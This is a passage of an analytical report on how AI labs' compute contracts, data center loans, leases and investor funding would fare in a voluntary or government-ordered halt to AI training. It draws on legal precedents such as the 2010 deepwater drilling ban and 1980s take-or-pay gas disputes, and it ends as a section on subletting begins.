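The lenders could not demand their money back at once. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the parent company can repair the ratio by putting new equity into the subsidiary, which in this example would take about $0.9 billion. After most quarters the parent has roughly 75 days to do this. Eventually it can do so in no more than three months out of any four, so it could not cover for a customer indefinitely.

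The agreement also fixes the order in which the subsidiary spends its cash. Running costs such as utilities and insurance come first, then interest, then principal, then the reserve. The parent, CoreWeave, normally gets what is left. If a breach of a customer's contract is serious enough to allow termination, the leftover money goes into a locked account instead. CoreWeave could therefore lose its income from the customer that is still paying, even before the loan is in default.

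Several events can put the loan in default.

| Event | Can CoreWeave still avoid default? |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary misses a loan payment | Yes, if the parent supplies the cash in time |
| The ratio falls below 1.35 | Yes, if the parent adds enough equity in time |
| A customer defaults, with serious harm to the subsidiary | Yes, by replacing the contract within 90 days |
| A customer contract is suspended or blocked by a court | Yes, by replacing the contract within 90 days |
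| Either side terminates a customer contract in full | No, unless the lenders agree to waive it |
| Either side terminates a data center lease in full | No, unless the lenders agree to waive it |

A replacement customer has to be comparable to the old one, and the new terms must leave the subsidiary able to repay the loan. With chips in short supply, CoreWeave might well find such a customer within 90 days, unless every lab had halted training.

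If a government ordered a halt and a lab suspended its compute contract as a result, the rule on suspended contracts would give CoreWeave 90 days to replace that contract. A suspension of a few weeks would probably do no lasting harm, but one that lasted a year could put the loan in default.

Once the loan is in default, the lenders can accelerate it, making the whole loan due at once. On the example campus, a cloud company that had made two yearly payments would suddenly owe $16.1 billion instead of its next payment of $6.3 billion. CoreWeave would also owe a premium if its lenders accelerated the loan within the first three years. Few borrowers could raise that much quickly, especially after losing their main customer, so acceleration mostly gives lenders the power to take the chips or dictate new terms.

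A cross-default clause protects a lender against trouble elsewhere in the borrower's business by making default on one debt count as default on another. CoreWeave's clause applies when a default makes another debt of more than $35 million fall due early. It covers debts of the subsidiary, the companies below it and the company that directly owns it, but not CoreWeave's debts in general. A default on a different CoreWeave loan would therefore not automatically cause a default on this one through this clause, but it might through the parent's guarantee, which has separate triggers.

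These terms give CoreWeave a reason to keep a contract in force even if the customer stops paying, because terminating it would end the 90-day grace period. CoreWeave also needs the lenders' consent before it waives a customer's breach or changes a contract in a way that would seriously harm the subsidiary. A lab that wanted to postpone its payments during a halt might therefore need approval from lenders with whom it has no contract.

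### A bond that depends on a data center lease

Lenders to landlords rely on rent in much the same way. Kohli and colleagues note that many data center loans depend on one main tenant. If that tenant is financially weak, lenders want a guarantee from a stronger company, or confidence that the landlord could rent the building to someone else.

In October 2025, for example, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds to build a data center in Barker, New York, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of lawsuits that the boom might cause. The bonds pay 7.75 percent interest, or about $248 million a year. Fluidstack, a small cloud company, will rent the site under ten-year leases and run chips there for AI customers.

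Fluidstack would be a risky tenant on its own, so Google backs its rent. If Fluidstack defaults, Google either pays a termination fee or takes over the leases. In return, Google received the right to buy up to 14 percent of TeraWulf. The bonds are still rated below investment grade, but investors placed about $10 billion of orders for them.

If one of Fluidstack's customers halted training and stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe TeraWulf rent. Google would either take over the leases or pay the fee if Fluidstack could not pay. TeraWulf could keep paying its bondholders from the rent if Google took over the leases. If Google paid the fee, the bondholders' position would depend on how much of the debt the fee covered and whether TeraWulf could find another tenant.

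Google's support helps only if the leases take effect, and Kohli and colleagues warn that construction delays can prevent this. Construction delays might therefore be a greater risk to bondholders than a tenant halting training.

### Money that can stop without a default

A lab can run short of cash during a halt even if it makes every payment and nobody in the chain defaults, because investors can attach conditions to money they have not yet provided. Anthropic has two large agreements of this kind, both with companies that also sell it computing capacity.

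| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Further funding available | Up to $20 billion, through December 2030 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion |
| Main conditions | Revenue over the previous twelve months, and terms in certain compute agreements | Compute-capacity milestones |
| If Anthropic misses a target | Google can defer the money tied to it | The next $5 billion does not become available |

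According to Zinner, Anthropic had drawn none of Google's $20 billion by June 30 and told investors that it had exceeded the revenue targets in the past. Rijo puts the amount that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, which probably includes the $10 billion that Google has already invested. The $20 billion could shrink by up to half if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, though Anthropic would presumably receive the money for those shares instead.

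Together, the two agreements could provide up to $35 billion, about half of the $70.7 billion Anthropic must pay under its purchase and lease commitments in the year to September 2027. The money could be very useful in a long halt, but Anthropic might then find it harder to meet the conditions.

A short halt should have little effect on Google's funding of Anthropic because the targets are based on a full year's revenue. Suppose a lab took in $54 billion over the past year and now takes in $6 billion a month. If it halted training and its sales stopped growing, it would take in $72 billion over the next twelve months, enough to meet a target of $65 billion but not one of $80 billion. Anthropic redacted the real targets, so outsiders can't tell how much growth it needs. If competitors kept training and took its customers, it could miss even a modest target.

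The effect on Amazon's funding depends on what counts as a milestone, which Anthropic also blacked out. If the milestones measure capacity that Amazon has delivered, Anthropic could reach them during a halt as long as construction continued. If they measure capacity that Anthropic has ordered or is using, a halt could delay them. Anthropic might then save money by putting off new capacity but lose access to the next $5 billion.

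Anthropic would not have to repay money it had already received if it missed either kind of target. It could still pay some chip rent with Broadcom's notes, but otherwise it would have to use its own cash, find other investors or cut spending.

New loans could also become more expensive during a halt. The interest margin on CoreWeave's loans rose by a percentage point between May and August 2026 even without a halt, partly because the later loan was backed by weaker contracts. An extra percentage point on a $25 billion loan adds $250 million in interest in the first year. A cloud company that already has a loan keeps its agreed margin, so higher margins would first affect companies that still had to borrow for their next campus.

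### How far one missed payment could spread

Suppose the lab on the example campus runs out of money after two years and stops paying. The cloud company ends the contract and looks for another customer. Who loses depends mostly on what that customer will pay. The table assumes that the cloud company pays rent and running costs before it pays the lender.

| New customer pays per year | Rent and running costs of $3 billion | Loan payment of $6.3 billion |
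|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| $6 billion | Paid in full | $3.3 billion short |
| $2 billion | $1 billion short | Nothing paid |

At $10 billion, the cloud company bears the whole loss, and its yearly surplus falls from $2.7 billion to $0.7 billion. At $6 billion, the lender also loses money unless the cloud company can cover the shortfall from its other business. The landlord loses rent only if the chips earn very little or the cloud company goes bankrupt.

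In a bankruptcy, the cloud company could give up the lease with 13 years and $26 billion of rent remaining. American law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth, or roughly $4 billion in this case, and the landlord might collect only part of that. The landlord would keep the building, but repayment of its own loan would then depend on how quickly it found a new tenant.

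Large cloud companies would absorb most losses before they reached lenders. Microsoft or Amazon could lose a lab's payments for a year and still pay their landlords and bondholders. Oracle is less able to absorb such losses. Quinn Emanuel lists about $66 billion of debt behind data centers tied to Oracle in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, including the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle uses for OpenAI. If Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays, OpenAI's missed payments would hurt those lenders only if Oracle also stopped paying.

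The structure of each loan matters more at a specialist such as CoreWeave. CoreWeave describes its March loan as non-recourse, which generally means the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but not the parent's. A default on that loan could leave the lenders with a loss while the rest of CoreWeave kept operating. CoreWeave guaranteed the May loan, so losses on it could reach the parent and weaken its ability to support its other subsidiaries.

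CoreWeave also depends heavily on a few customers. At the end of September 2025 it had a backlog of $55.6 billion, and OpenAI's commitments of up to $22.4 billion equaled about 40 percent of it. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave might have to support several subsidiaries at once. These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI's share may have changed a lot since.

Outside the cloud companies, private credit funds carry much of the risk. These funds lend money from investors such as insurers and pension funds. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies have risen from almost nothing to more than $200 billion in a few years, according to Quinn Emanuel. Companies sold $182 billion of data center debt in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before. Adding the two figures would count some loans twice.

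Central banks have begun to worry about this borrowing. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt. That would mean well over $1 trillion of new borrowing. Quinn Emanuel reports similar concerns at the Federal Reserve and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

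Most of this debt would be safe if only one lab defaulted. Defaults at several labs would be much more dangerous because lenders would all be trying to sell similar chips at the same time. On the example campus, the lender is owed $16.1 billion after two years. If it sold the chips for $10 billion, it would lose $6.1 billion before any payment from a guarantor. If sales from other campuses pushed the price down to $5 billion, it would lose $11.1 billion.

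## When a halt legally excuses payment

A lab that stops paying during a halt is not in default if its contract or the general law excuses the payment. The loss then falls on the cloud company, which has to look for its own legal excuse for not paying its landlord, utility and lender.

Whether a halt legally excuses payment depends on whether the lab chooses to stop training, a government orders it to stop, or a government bans the data center from operating.

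### Four grounds for not paying

A force majeure clause excuses a party when a listed event outside its control prevents it from performing. A party whose contract lacks the clause cannot use this excuse, because force majeure is "a creature of contract," according to a brief by the law firm Bracewell, quoted in its *Win Declared in West African Offshore Drilling Case*. New York courts read these clauses narrowly and usually excuse a party only if the clause includes the event that prevented performance, according to Mitchell Williams' *Federal Appellate Court Addresses Claims of Excused Performance Related to Coal Shipments* (2021).

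A change-in-law clause sets in advance who bears the cost of new laws and regulations. It may change the price, suspend the contract or let one side terminate. Many of these clauses protect the supplier by letting it pass new costs on to the customer, which does not help a lab.

Courts can apply the other two grounds even if the contract doesn't mention them. Impracticability excuses a party when performance becomes extremely difficult or expensive because of an event that both sides assumed would not happen. Frustration of purpose applies when a party could still perform but has lost the whole reason for the deal.

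*Commercial Impracticability in Mineral Transactions* traces both doctrines to English cases. In 1863 a court released the owner of a music hall from a contract to rent it out because the hall had burned down. In 1903 a court released a man from a contract to rent a room for watching Edward VII's coronation procession because the king was ill and the procession did not take place on the planned day.

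None of the four helps a lab that halts by choice, because the lab itself caused the halt and can still pay. The same is true if every lab stops together under a voluntary agreement, such as the common limits that Pachocki has suggested.

A halt at the government's informal request is harder to classify. In 1976 a federal appeals court excused the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late, because it had put military production first when officials asked it to. A lab could cite that case, but its only obligation as a customer is to pay, whereas McDonnell Douglas was a supplier that could not build its planes on time.

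### Why an order against training may leave the bill intact

A government order is at least outside the lab's control, but the lab still has to show that the order prevents it from paying. This argument usually fails because the order bans only training. The cloud company can still deliver working chips, the lab can use them for inference, and paying for them remains legal and possible.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a similar problem in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano, Incorporated* (1985). International Minerals ran a potash plant in New Mexico and had a take-or-pay contract for natural gas from Llano. To comply with a new state rule on air pollution, it shut down equipment that used about 60 percent of its gas. It then took less than the contract minimum for 18 months, and the trial court ordered it to pay Llano about $3.4 million. Llano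 had already resold the gas at a higher price.

The appeals court agreed that the force majeure clause did not excuse payment. A take-or-pay buyer can perform either by taking the gas and paying for it or by just paying. The pollution rule could at most prevent the buyer from taking the gas.

International Minerals won anyway because a separate clause required an adjustment to the minimum bill if the buyer was "unable to receive" gas for reasons beyond its reasonable control. The court took "unable" to cover anything impracticable, and the company had found no workable way to obey the rule and keep burning the gas. It therefore owed nothing for the gas it had not taken.

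A clause like that could save a lab billions of dollars. Suppose the example campus has the $10 billion minimum spend, and a year-long order cuts the lab's use to $6 billion. The lab would probably owe the full $10 billion under an ordinary force majeure clause, but might owe only $6 billion under International Minerals' clause. However, International Minerals had no other use for the gas, and a lab that could sell more inference would struggle to show that it was "unable" to use the chips.

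Courts have been less willing to excuse payment when a regulation only makes a contract unprofitable. Drummond, a coal company, had promised to ship at least 3.1 million tons a year through Kinder Morgan's terminal in Charleston, South Carolina, or pay for the shortfall. It stopped paying in the ninth year of a ten-year contract, arguing that environmental rules had destroyed the market for imported coal. According to Mitchell Williams, the courts rejected its defenses of force majeure, impossibility and frustration under New York law. Some coal plants near the terminal were still running, and financial hardship was no excuse.

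A wartime case about a car showroom is closer to a training halt. In 1941 a tenant in California leased a building to sell new cars. A few months later, the government banned most such sales. The landlord offered to lower the rent and allow other uses, but the tenant left. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the state's supreme court held that he still owed rent because he could have sold cars to the few buyers the government still allowed, or used the building for something else. A lab that can still run inference has a much more valuable use for its data center than that tenant had for his showroom.

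Labs' public statements might also weaken their case. Drummond lost partly because the courts thought a sophisticated company should have foreseen new regulation. Its contract specified who would pay the costs of environmental rules that affected the terminal. A lab that signs a compute contract in late 2026, after its chief executive has proposed a law that could block training, would struggle to argue that a halt was unforeseeable. It would have a somewhat better argument for a contract signed in 2023.

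Lobbying for a halt carries a smaller risk. Most states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods, and its official commentary denies the excuse to a party that "causes or colludes in inducing" the government's action. International Minerals had helped write the pollution rule and complied with it early. The Tenth Circuit did not hold this against the company, because the rule served the public and courts should encourage cooperation with regulators. A lab that openly supported a general safety law would probably be in a similar position, but one that privately asked for an order to escape an expensive contract would not.

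### A ban on operating the data center

If a government shuts down the site, the cloud company cannot deliver working chips there. The lab then usually owes nothing, as with any other undelivered capacity, and the cloud company may also be excused for failing to deliver. But if the contract lets the cloud company use another site, it may be able to move the work there and keep billing.

In a year-long shutdown of the example campus, the lab would save $12 billion, but the cloud company would still owe $2 billion in rent, $6.3 billion on its loan and perhaps $0.26 billion in minimum demand charges. It would have no income from the site to pay this $8.6 billion.

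A data center tenant would be more likely to be excused from rent than from its other payments, although many commercial leases exclude rent from their force majeure clauses. During the pandemic, a bankruptcy court in Illinois let a restaurant reduce its rent while the state banned indoor dining, because its force majeure clause covered government orders. The restaurant could still use its kitchen for takeout, so the court held that it owed at least a quarter of the rent. Courts in New York mostly refused to excuse tenants whose shops had to close for a few months.

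The length of the ban matters because a temporary obstacle normally suspends a duty without ending it. A tenant with 13 years left on its lease can't easily argue that a three-month shutdown has destroyed the lease's purpose. The tenant would have a stronger case under a permanent ban, especially if the lease allowed only the banned use. When Prohibition closed American saloons, some courts released tenants whose leases allowed only a saloon.

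Loan payments are much harder to get out of, because a ban on running chips does not prevent the borrower from paying. Chip leases can be just as strict. In many states, a business that leases equipment through a finance company must keep paying once it has accepted the equipment, even if the equipment proves useless. Lawyers call this a "hell or high water" obligation. Anthropic's lease with AI XPV Platform probably works this way, but its terms are not public.

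A buyer that has ordered chips but cannot run them at the banned site can usually still accept them and send them elsewhere or resell them. The buyer might be excused from paying if the seller had built the racks for that one building and both sides had assumed the building would be open.

Governments have so far shown more interest in stopping data center construction than in halting AI training. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counted bills for data center moratoriums in at least eleven state legislatures by early 2026, and more than fifty local moratoriums in force. If a moratorium prevented a building from opening, the lab's payments for it might never begin.

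### The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling

The closest precedent for an ordered training halt is probably the ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. In May 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill, the US government stopped most deepwater drilling there for six months. McCulley's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch* reports that oil companies were renting 33 deepwater rigs in the Gulf at the time. Like an AI lab under a training halt, they had rented expensive equipment years in advance and suddenly could not use it for its main purpose.

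Anadarko declared force majeure on three of its four Gulf rigs, according to Rigzone's *Tapering Utilization in Gulf of Mexico Likely*. Noble Corporation, which owned one of the three, rejected the claim, replying that the rig was ready to drill, that the moratorium still allowed many kinds of work, and that Anadarko could use the rig at its properties abroad. A cloud company could make almost the same reply to a lab, with inference as the permitted work.

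Other companies' operations gave Noble's argument some support. McCulley reported that 18 of the 33 rigs were working in mid-June. Two were drilling relief wells for the spill, and others were servicing existing wells, which the ban allowed.

Even a valid force majeure claim would not have ended the payments immediately. Noble Corporation's contracts generally required the customer to keep paying 80 to 100 percent of the daily rate for 15 to 30 days, after which either side could terminate. Transocean (2010), the largest rig owner in the Gulf, had similar terms, with 85 to 100 percent of the rate due for 30 to 60 days. Some of its contracts required the customer to pay the full rate for the rest of the term even after terminating for force majeure.

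Transocean told investors that its 14 Gulf rigs had $7.6 billion of business under contract. It could lose $2.1 billion of that, or about 28 percent, if its customers had the right to terminate and used it. Even then, customers would still have to pay most of what they had agreed to.

On the example campus, a clause that required 90 percent of the normal rate for 30 days would cost the lab about $0.9 billion before either side could terminate the contract. The cloud company might terminate if only one lab had to halt, to rent out the chips at a higher price. If every lab had to halt, the lab would be more likely than the cloud company to terminate.

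Several oil companies tried to get out of their rig contracts. Statoil moved to end two that ran until October 2013 (Baskin 2010, *Statoil Moves To End Contracts For US Gulf Drilling*). One of the two cost $482,000 a day, so nearly $600 million of payments remained on it.

Anadarko settled its two best-documented disputes without resolving whether the moratorium had excused it. In May 2011, Anadarko and Diamond Offshore dropped all their claims over one rig on the day they announced two new five-year contracts worth up to $1.8 billion (Marine Link, *Diamond Offshore Drilling, Two New-Build Drillships*, 2011). A year later, Anadarko settled with Noble over a claim of about $100 million (Hawkins, *Anadarko, Noble Settle $100M Post-Spill Rig Contract Fight*, 2012).

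Many other companies avoided lawsuits by agreeing on a lower standby rate while the ban lasted. Each day a Transocean rig spent on standby extended its contract by a day. Noble put another rig on standby and agreed to negotiate a new contract for the remaining term at $397,500 a day, according to NS Energy's *Noble signs agreement on Clyde Boudreaux* (2010).

Such a deal postpones payments more than it forgives them. If the lab on the example campus paid half price during a six-month ban and extended its contract by six months, it would pay $3 billion less during the ban, but $63 billion over the whole contract instead of $60 billion. It would get six more months of use at the end, though on older chips.

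The government lifted the ban in October 2010, after less than five months, which made waiting easier. The two sides also expected to need each other again. Labs and cloud companies are in a similar position, so a short ordered halt would probably lead to more renegotiation than litigation.

### A moratorium clause under English law

English law gives a halted lab fewer grounds for excusing payment than American law because it has no separate doctrine of impracticability. Its doctrine of frustration applies only when an event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed, and frustration ends the whole contract automatically. In 1981 the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to release the tenant of a warehouse whose only access road was closed for about 20 months of a ten-year lease.

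Even a force majeure clause that names the exact event may fail. Tullow, an oil company, rented a rig from Seadrill for about $600,000 a day to drill off Ghana. Their contract listed a "drilling moratorium imposed by the government" as force majeure, as quoted in CMS Law-Now's *Drilling down into termination for force majeure* (2018). An international tribunal hearing Ghana's border dispute with Côte d'Ivoire then ordered Ghana to allow no new drilling in the disputed waters, and Tullow used the clause to end the contract.

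The High Court ruled against Tullow in 2018. Tullow also lacked government approval for work it had planned in another field, and that was not force majeure. The contract required reasonable efforts to get around the obstacle, and the judge held that Tullow should have considered Seadrill's interest in drilling at wells the order did not affect, according to Haynes Boone's *Risky Business*. Tullow had to pay $273 million plus interest, according to Haynes Boone's *Haynes and Boone CDG Win Judgment in Offshore Drilling Dispute* (2018). (The firm represented Seadrill.)

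A lab whose contract listed a training moratorium as grounds for excusing payment could face the same difficulty. If the contract also required reasonable efforts to get around the order, the cloud company would argue that the lab could still use the chips for inference, and the lab might have to prove that it had no realistic way to use them.

### Gas pipelines that could not sell their gas

American gas pipeline companies tested take-or-pay contracts on a much larger scale in the 1980s. They had signed long contracts at high prices during a shortage. Then supply rose, demand fell, and they could not resell the gas they had promised to buy. An industry estimate put the payments that would accrue in 1986 alone at $7.2 billion. In mid-1987, a Denver lawyer listed 382 oil and gas cases, most of them involving take-or-pay, according to Texas Lawyer (2023).

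The pipeline companies often argued that federal regulation had changed the market and that this was force majeure, but courts tended to be unsympathetic. *The Rules of the Game* describes one case in which a buyer claimed that the failure of its markets was force majeure, and lost. The standard American gas contract now excludes economic hardship and the loss of the buyer's markets from force majeure, but it does include government action, according to UT Law CLE's *Force Majeure and NAESB*.

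The pipeline company Panhandle Eastern tried other defenses in the Fifth Circuit's *Universal Resources Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Co.* (1987). It signed a 15-year contract in 1982, took too little gas in 1983 and 1984, and refused to pay the $1.6 million it owed for the difference. The contract gave it the next five years to collect any gas it had paid for but not taken. Panhandle argued that the wells could never produce enough for it to collect that gas.

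The court made Panhandle pay because nothing about the wells had changed since the company signed the contract, and an experienced gas buyer should have known the risk. Panhandle had also assumed it would soon want more gas than the contract minimum, although its demand was falling. On rehearing, the Fifth Circuit added that other buyers with better evidence might still have other defenses.

A lab might make the same mistake if its contract let it use paid-for capacity later. That right would be worth little if, after the halt, the lab already needed all its chips and the cloud company had none to spare. *Universal Resources* suggests that the lab would still have to pay.

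Pipelines settled many of the other cases. Those that kept litigating risked large judgments, which ranged from $50 million to more than $600 million each, according to Looper (2011). The federal energy regulator then decided who should bear the cost of the settlements. Under its Order No. 500 of 1987, a pipeline that opened its network to other sellers' gas and absorbed 25 to 50 percent of the cost could charge its customers an equal amount as a fixed fee. It could try to recover any remainder through a surcharge on the gas it moved.

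| Of a $100 million settlement | Pipeline absorbs | Customers pay as a fixed fee | Surcharge on gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline takes a quarter | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Pipeline takes half | $50 million | $50 million | None |

An appeals court later rejected the regulator's way of dividing the fixed fee among customers, and the regulator had to revise it. But the principle of sharing remained, so gas customers paid for a large part of contracts they had never signed.

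No regulator could do the same for compute today. A commission set the pipelines' prices, and their customers had few alternatives. A lab's customers can leave if it adds a surcharge, so a similar arrangement would need new legislation or public money.

### Whether the state has to compensate

If a government orders a halt and the contracts don't excuse anyone from paying, the companies might ask the government to cover their losses. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts rarely apply this requirement to contracts that lose value because of a regulation.

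The leading case is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at less than the market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire production of steel plate for the following year to supply the war. Omnia never got its steel, and the Supreme Court awarded it nothing, holding that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated Omnia's contract.

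A cloud company could easily end up in Omnia's position. If an order stopped a lab from training and the lab validly suspended its contract, the cloud company would lose the payments because the government had regulated its customer. Under *Omnia*, the cloud company would be unlikely to receive compensation.

Courts still apply the rule. After the September 11 attacks, Congress put the federal government in charge of airport security, and the screening company Huntleigh lost its contracts with airlines. A federal appeals court denied it compensation in 2008. A claim is more plausible if the government targets a contract directly. In 2014 the same court let car dealers pursue a claim that the government had required General Motors and Chrysler to end the dealers' franchise agreements as a condition of the companies' bailout.

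The owner of the chips or the building could instead argue that the order has destroyed the value of its property. For most regulations, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The chips could still earn money from inference during a training halt, so the loss might be too small to require compensation. Even a total ban on using property may not require compensation if it is temporary. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation.

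The government would have a much clearer duty to pay if it seized the chips for its own use. It would also owe damages if it broke a contract in which it had promised not to impose a halt, or to cover the cost of one.

Germany compensated its nuclear companies for only part of their losses when it closed their plants. In 2010 it extended the plants' permitted lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it reversed the decision and set closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the closures were lawful and not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants.

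The court still required compensation in two situations. Some companies could no longer generate all the electricity that an earlier exit plan had allotted them. Others had invested in their plants during the few months when the extension was in force, and the reversal had made that spending useless. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE.

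If Germany's approach applied to AI, a lab or cloud company would have a stronger claim for money it spent because the government had recently encouraged it to build than for profits it had hoped to make. In the US, that encouragement would be one factor among several unless the government had made a binding promise.

Foreign investors may also have claims under investment treaties. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, brought such a claim against Germany in arbitration and dropped it as part of the 2021 deal. Quinn Emanuel expects investors in data centers to make similar claims when governments suddenly reverse permits or restrict access to the grid. A US company could not use these treaties against its own government.

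### Which payments survive which halt

The table gives the most likely answer under US law. An asterisk means the answer could change depending on contract wording the companies have not disclosed, including most of the wording in the labs' compute contracts.

| Payment | Lab stops by choice | Government bans training | Government bans operating the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab to cloud company, for compute | Owed | Probably owed* | Probably excused, unless another site can supply it* |
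| Tenant to landlord, for rent | Owed | Owed | Probably owed in a short ban, perhaps excused in a permanent one* |
| Buyer to generator, under a power purchase agreement | Owed | Owed | Probably owed* |
| Site to utility, for minimum charges | Owed | Owed | Probably owed |
| Buyer to chip seller, for a firm order | Owed | Probably owed* | Probably owed* |
| Lab to finance company, for leased chips | Owed | Probably owed* | Probably owed* |
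| Cloud company to lender | Owed | Owed | Owed |

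## How much fixed payments add to the cost of halting

A fixed compute payment can make a halt more expensive, even though the lab owes it whether or not it halts, because a more flexible contract would have let the lab stop paying. The added cost depends on what else the lab can do with the chips.

A sunk cost is one that no decision can change. The term usually refers to money already spent, but a future payment that the lab owes whether or not it stops training can be treated the same way. An avoidable cost is one that ends if the lab stops training, such as the price of training data it hasn't bought yet. An opportunity cost is the value of what the lab gives up by using its chips for one thing instead of another.

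Four yearly amounts determine what a halt costs the lab:

- V is the value that training would have produced.
- A is the other spending the lab saves by stopping.
- F is the fixed compute payment.
- R is what the freed capacity earns in another use.

| | Fixed contract | Pay-as-you-go at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Lab trains | V − A − F | V − A − F |
| Lab halts | R − F | 0 |
| Cost of halting | V − A − R | V − A − F |

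The fixed contract therefore adds (V − A − R) − (V − A − F), which is F − R. V and A cancel out, so the calculation doesn't require the value of the next frontier model, which nobody knows.

If R is larger than F, the fixed contract adds nothing to the cost of halting. A lab with a pay-as-you-go contract would keep the chips too, since it could earn more from them than they cost.

### The example campus

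Suppose the lab uses the whole campus for training that would produce $20 billion of value a year, and stopping would save $1 billion of other spending. Both figures are invented, and electricity would be only a small part of the saving. F is $12 billion.

| Freed chips earn (R) | Cost of halting, fixed contract | Cost of halting, pay-as-you-go | Added by the fixed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion, all of F | $7 billion | $7 billion | None |
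| $7.2 billion, 60% of F | $11.8 billion | $7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Nothing | $19 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion |

If training would produce $40 billion instead, every halt in the table costs $20 billion more, but the last column stays the same. Fixed payments therefore matter little to a lab that expects enormous profits from its next model, but they can change the decision when training is only just worthwhile. With R at $7.2 billion, a lab on pay-as-you-go would stop if training were worth less than $12 billion after other costs, while a lab with a fixed contract would stop only if it were worth less than $7.2 billion. A lab that halts for safety has in effect subtracted the expected harm from V, which could easily bring V below both thresholds.

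For a six-week halt, the $4.8 billion a year comes to about $0.55 billion. If the lab needs the first two weeks to move other work onto the chips, the figure rises to about $0.83 billion, so short halts can cost more per week than long ones.

Assuming equal prices favors pay-as-you-go, since labs pay extra for flexibility. Suppose flexible capacity costs 20 percent more, or $14.4 billion a year. Over five years with one year-long halt, the lab pays $57.6 billion under the flexible contract. Under the fixed contract it pays $60 billion and earns back $7.2 billion, so the net cost is lower, at $52.8 billion. With two years of halting, the flexible contract is cheaper, at $43.2 billion compared with $45.6 billion for the fixed one.

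F − R is a cost to the lab, not to the economy as a whole. If the lab could walk away, the cloud company would lose F and have to find someone else to pay R, but the chips and the building would be the same. A government weighing a halt should count V − A − R once, regardless of the contract terms, and treat F − R as a question of who bears the loss.

### How much compute a halt would free

F in the formula covers only the chips that the halt frees. If half the campus serves customers and keeps running, F is $6 billion. With R at 60 percent, the fixed contract then adds $2.4 billion to the cost of halting.

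Anthropic's prospectus gives the best public evidence on the split between research and serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and had $2.4 billion in cost of revenue for serving customers. On these figures, research would account for about 80 percent of the two combined.

That is probably a little high. According to Sacra, which analyzes private companies, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.9 billion for the first half, which is less than the $9.7 billion reported for research alone, so the research figure presumably includes some costs other than compute. If the whole $2.4 billion was compute, about $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion, or 73 percent, went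 to everything else.

OpenAI has published nothing as detailed. Its audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Neither cost figure separates training from inference. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on inference, a split close to Anthropic's in 2026.

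Epoch AI also estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and unreleased models, and much less to the final training runs of released models. The cost of a halt therefore depends a good deal on whether it covers research. A lab that stops frontier training but continues smaller experiments, as Anthropic is doing, may free only a modest share of its chips. A halt that also covered research could free nearly three quarters of them.

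### Selling more inference

A lab that has customers waiting can use the freed chips to serve them. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times its cost of revenue. If extra chips earned anything like that, R would be far above F and the fixed contract would add nothing to the cost of halting.

Customer demand limits how much more Anthropic could sell. To use all of its first-half compute for customers, it would have had to serve about 3.7 times as much as it did. Its revenue grew by roughly 47 percent between the second and third quarters, based on figures from Forlini and Sacra. At that pace, filling the chips would take about ten months, and growth might well slow if Anthropic had no new models to sell. It could cut prices to fill them faster, but it would then earn less from its existing customers too.

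Anthropic could also use the freed training chips for inference and let its more expensive short-term compute contracts lapse. Each chip would then save more than it cost, so R would exceed F for that part of the capacity. The savings would come only as those contracts expired.

Hardware is not much of an obstacle to switching from training to inference, because chips that train models can generally run them too. Inference does make less use of the very fast links among the thousands of chips in a training cluster. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, and this should make the switch easier. A lab that runs everything on one kind of chip has less to rearrange but fewer places to send the work.

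A cluster that disappoints its owner can still be valuable to someone else. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its others. SpaceX later rented the site to Anthropic.

### Safety research

A lab that halts because its models are not safe enough will want chips for safety research. This research brings in no revenue, so R has to be the amount the lab would willingly pay for it. If the lab would have rented chips at the market price to do the same research, R equals that price. R is much lower if the lab runs low-value experiments only because it already has the chips.

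Safety research would be unlikely to use a whole campus. Suppose 100 researchers each use 100 chips all year, at $9 per chip per hour. Those 10,000 chips would cost about $0.8 billion, or 7 percent of the lab's payment for the campus. Automated researchers could use much more, if the terms of the halt allowed it and people could keep up with the results.

### Subletting and resale

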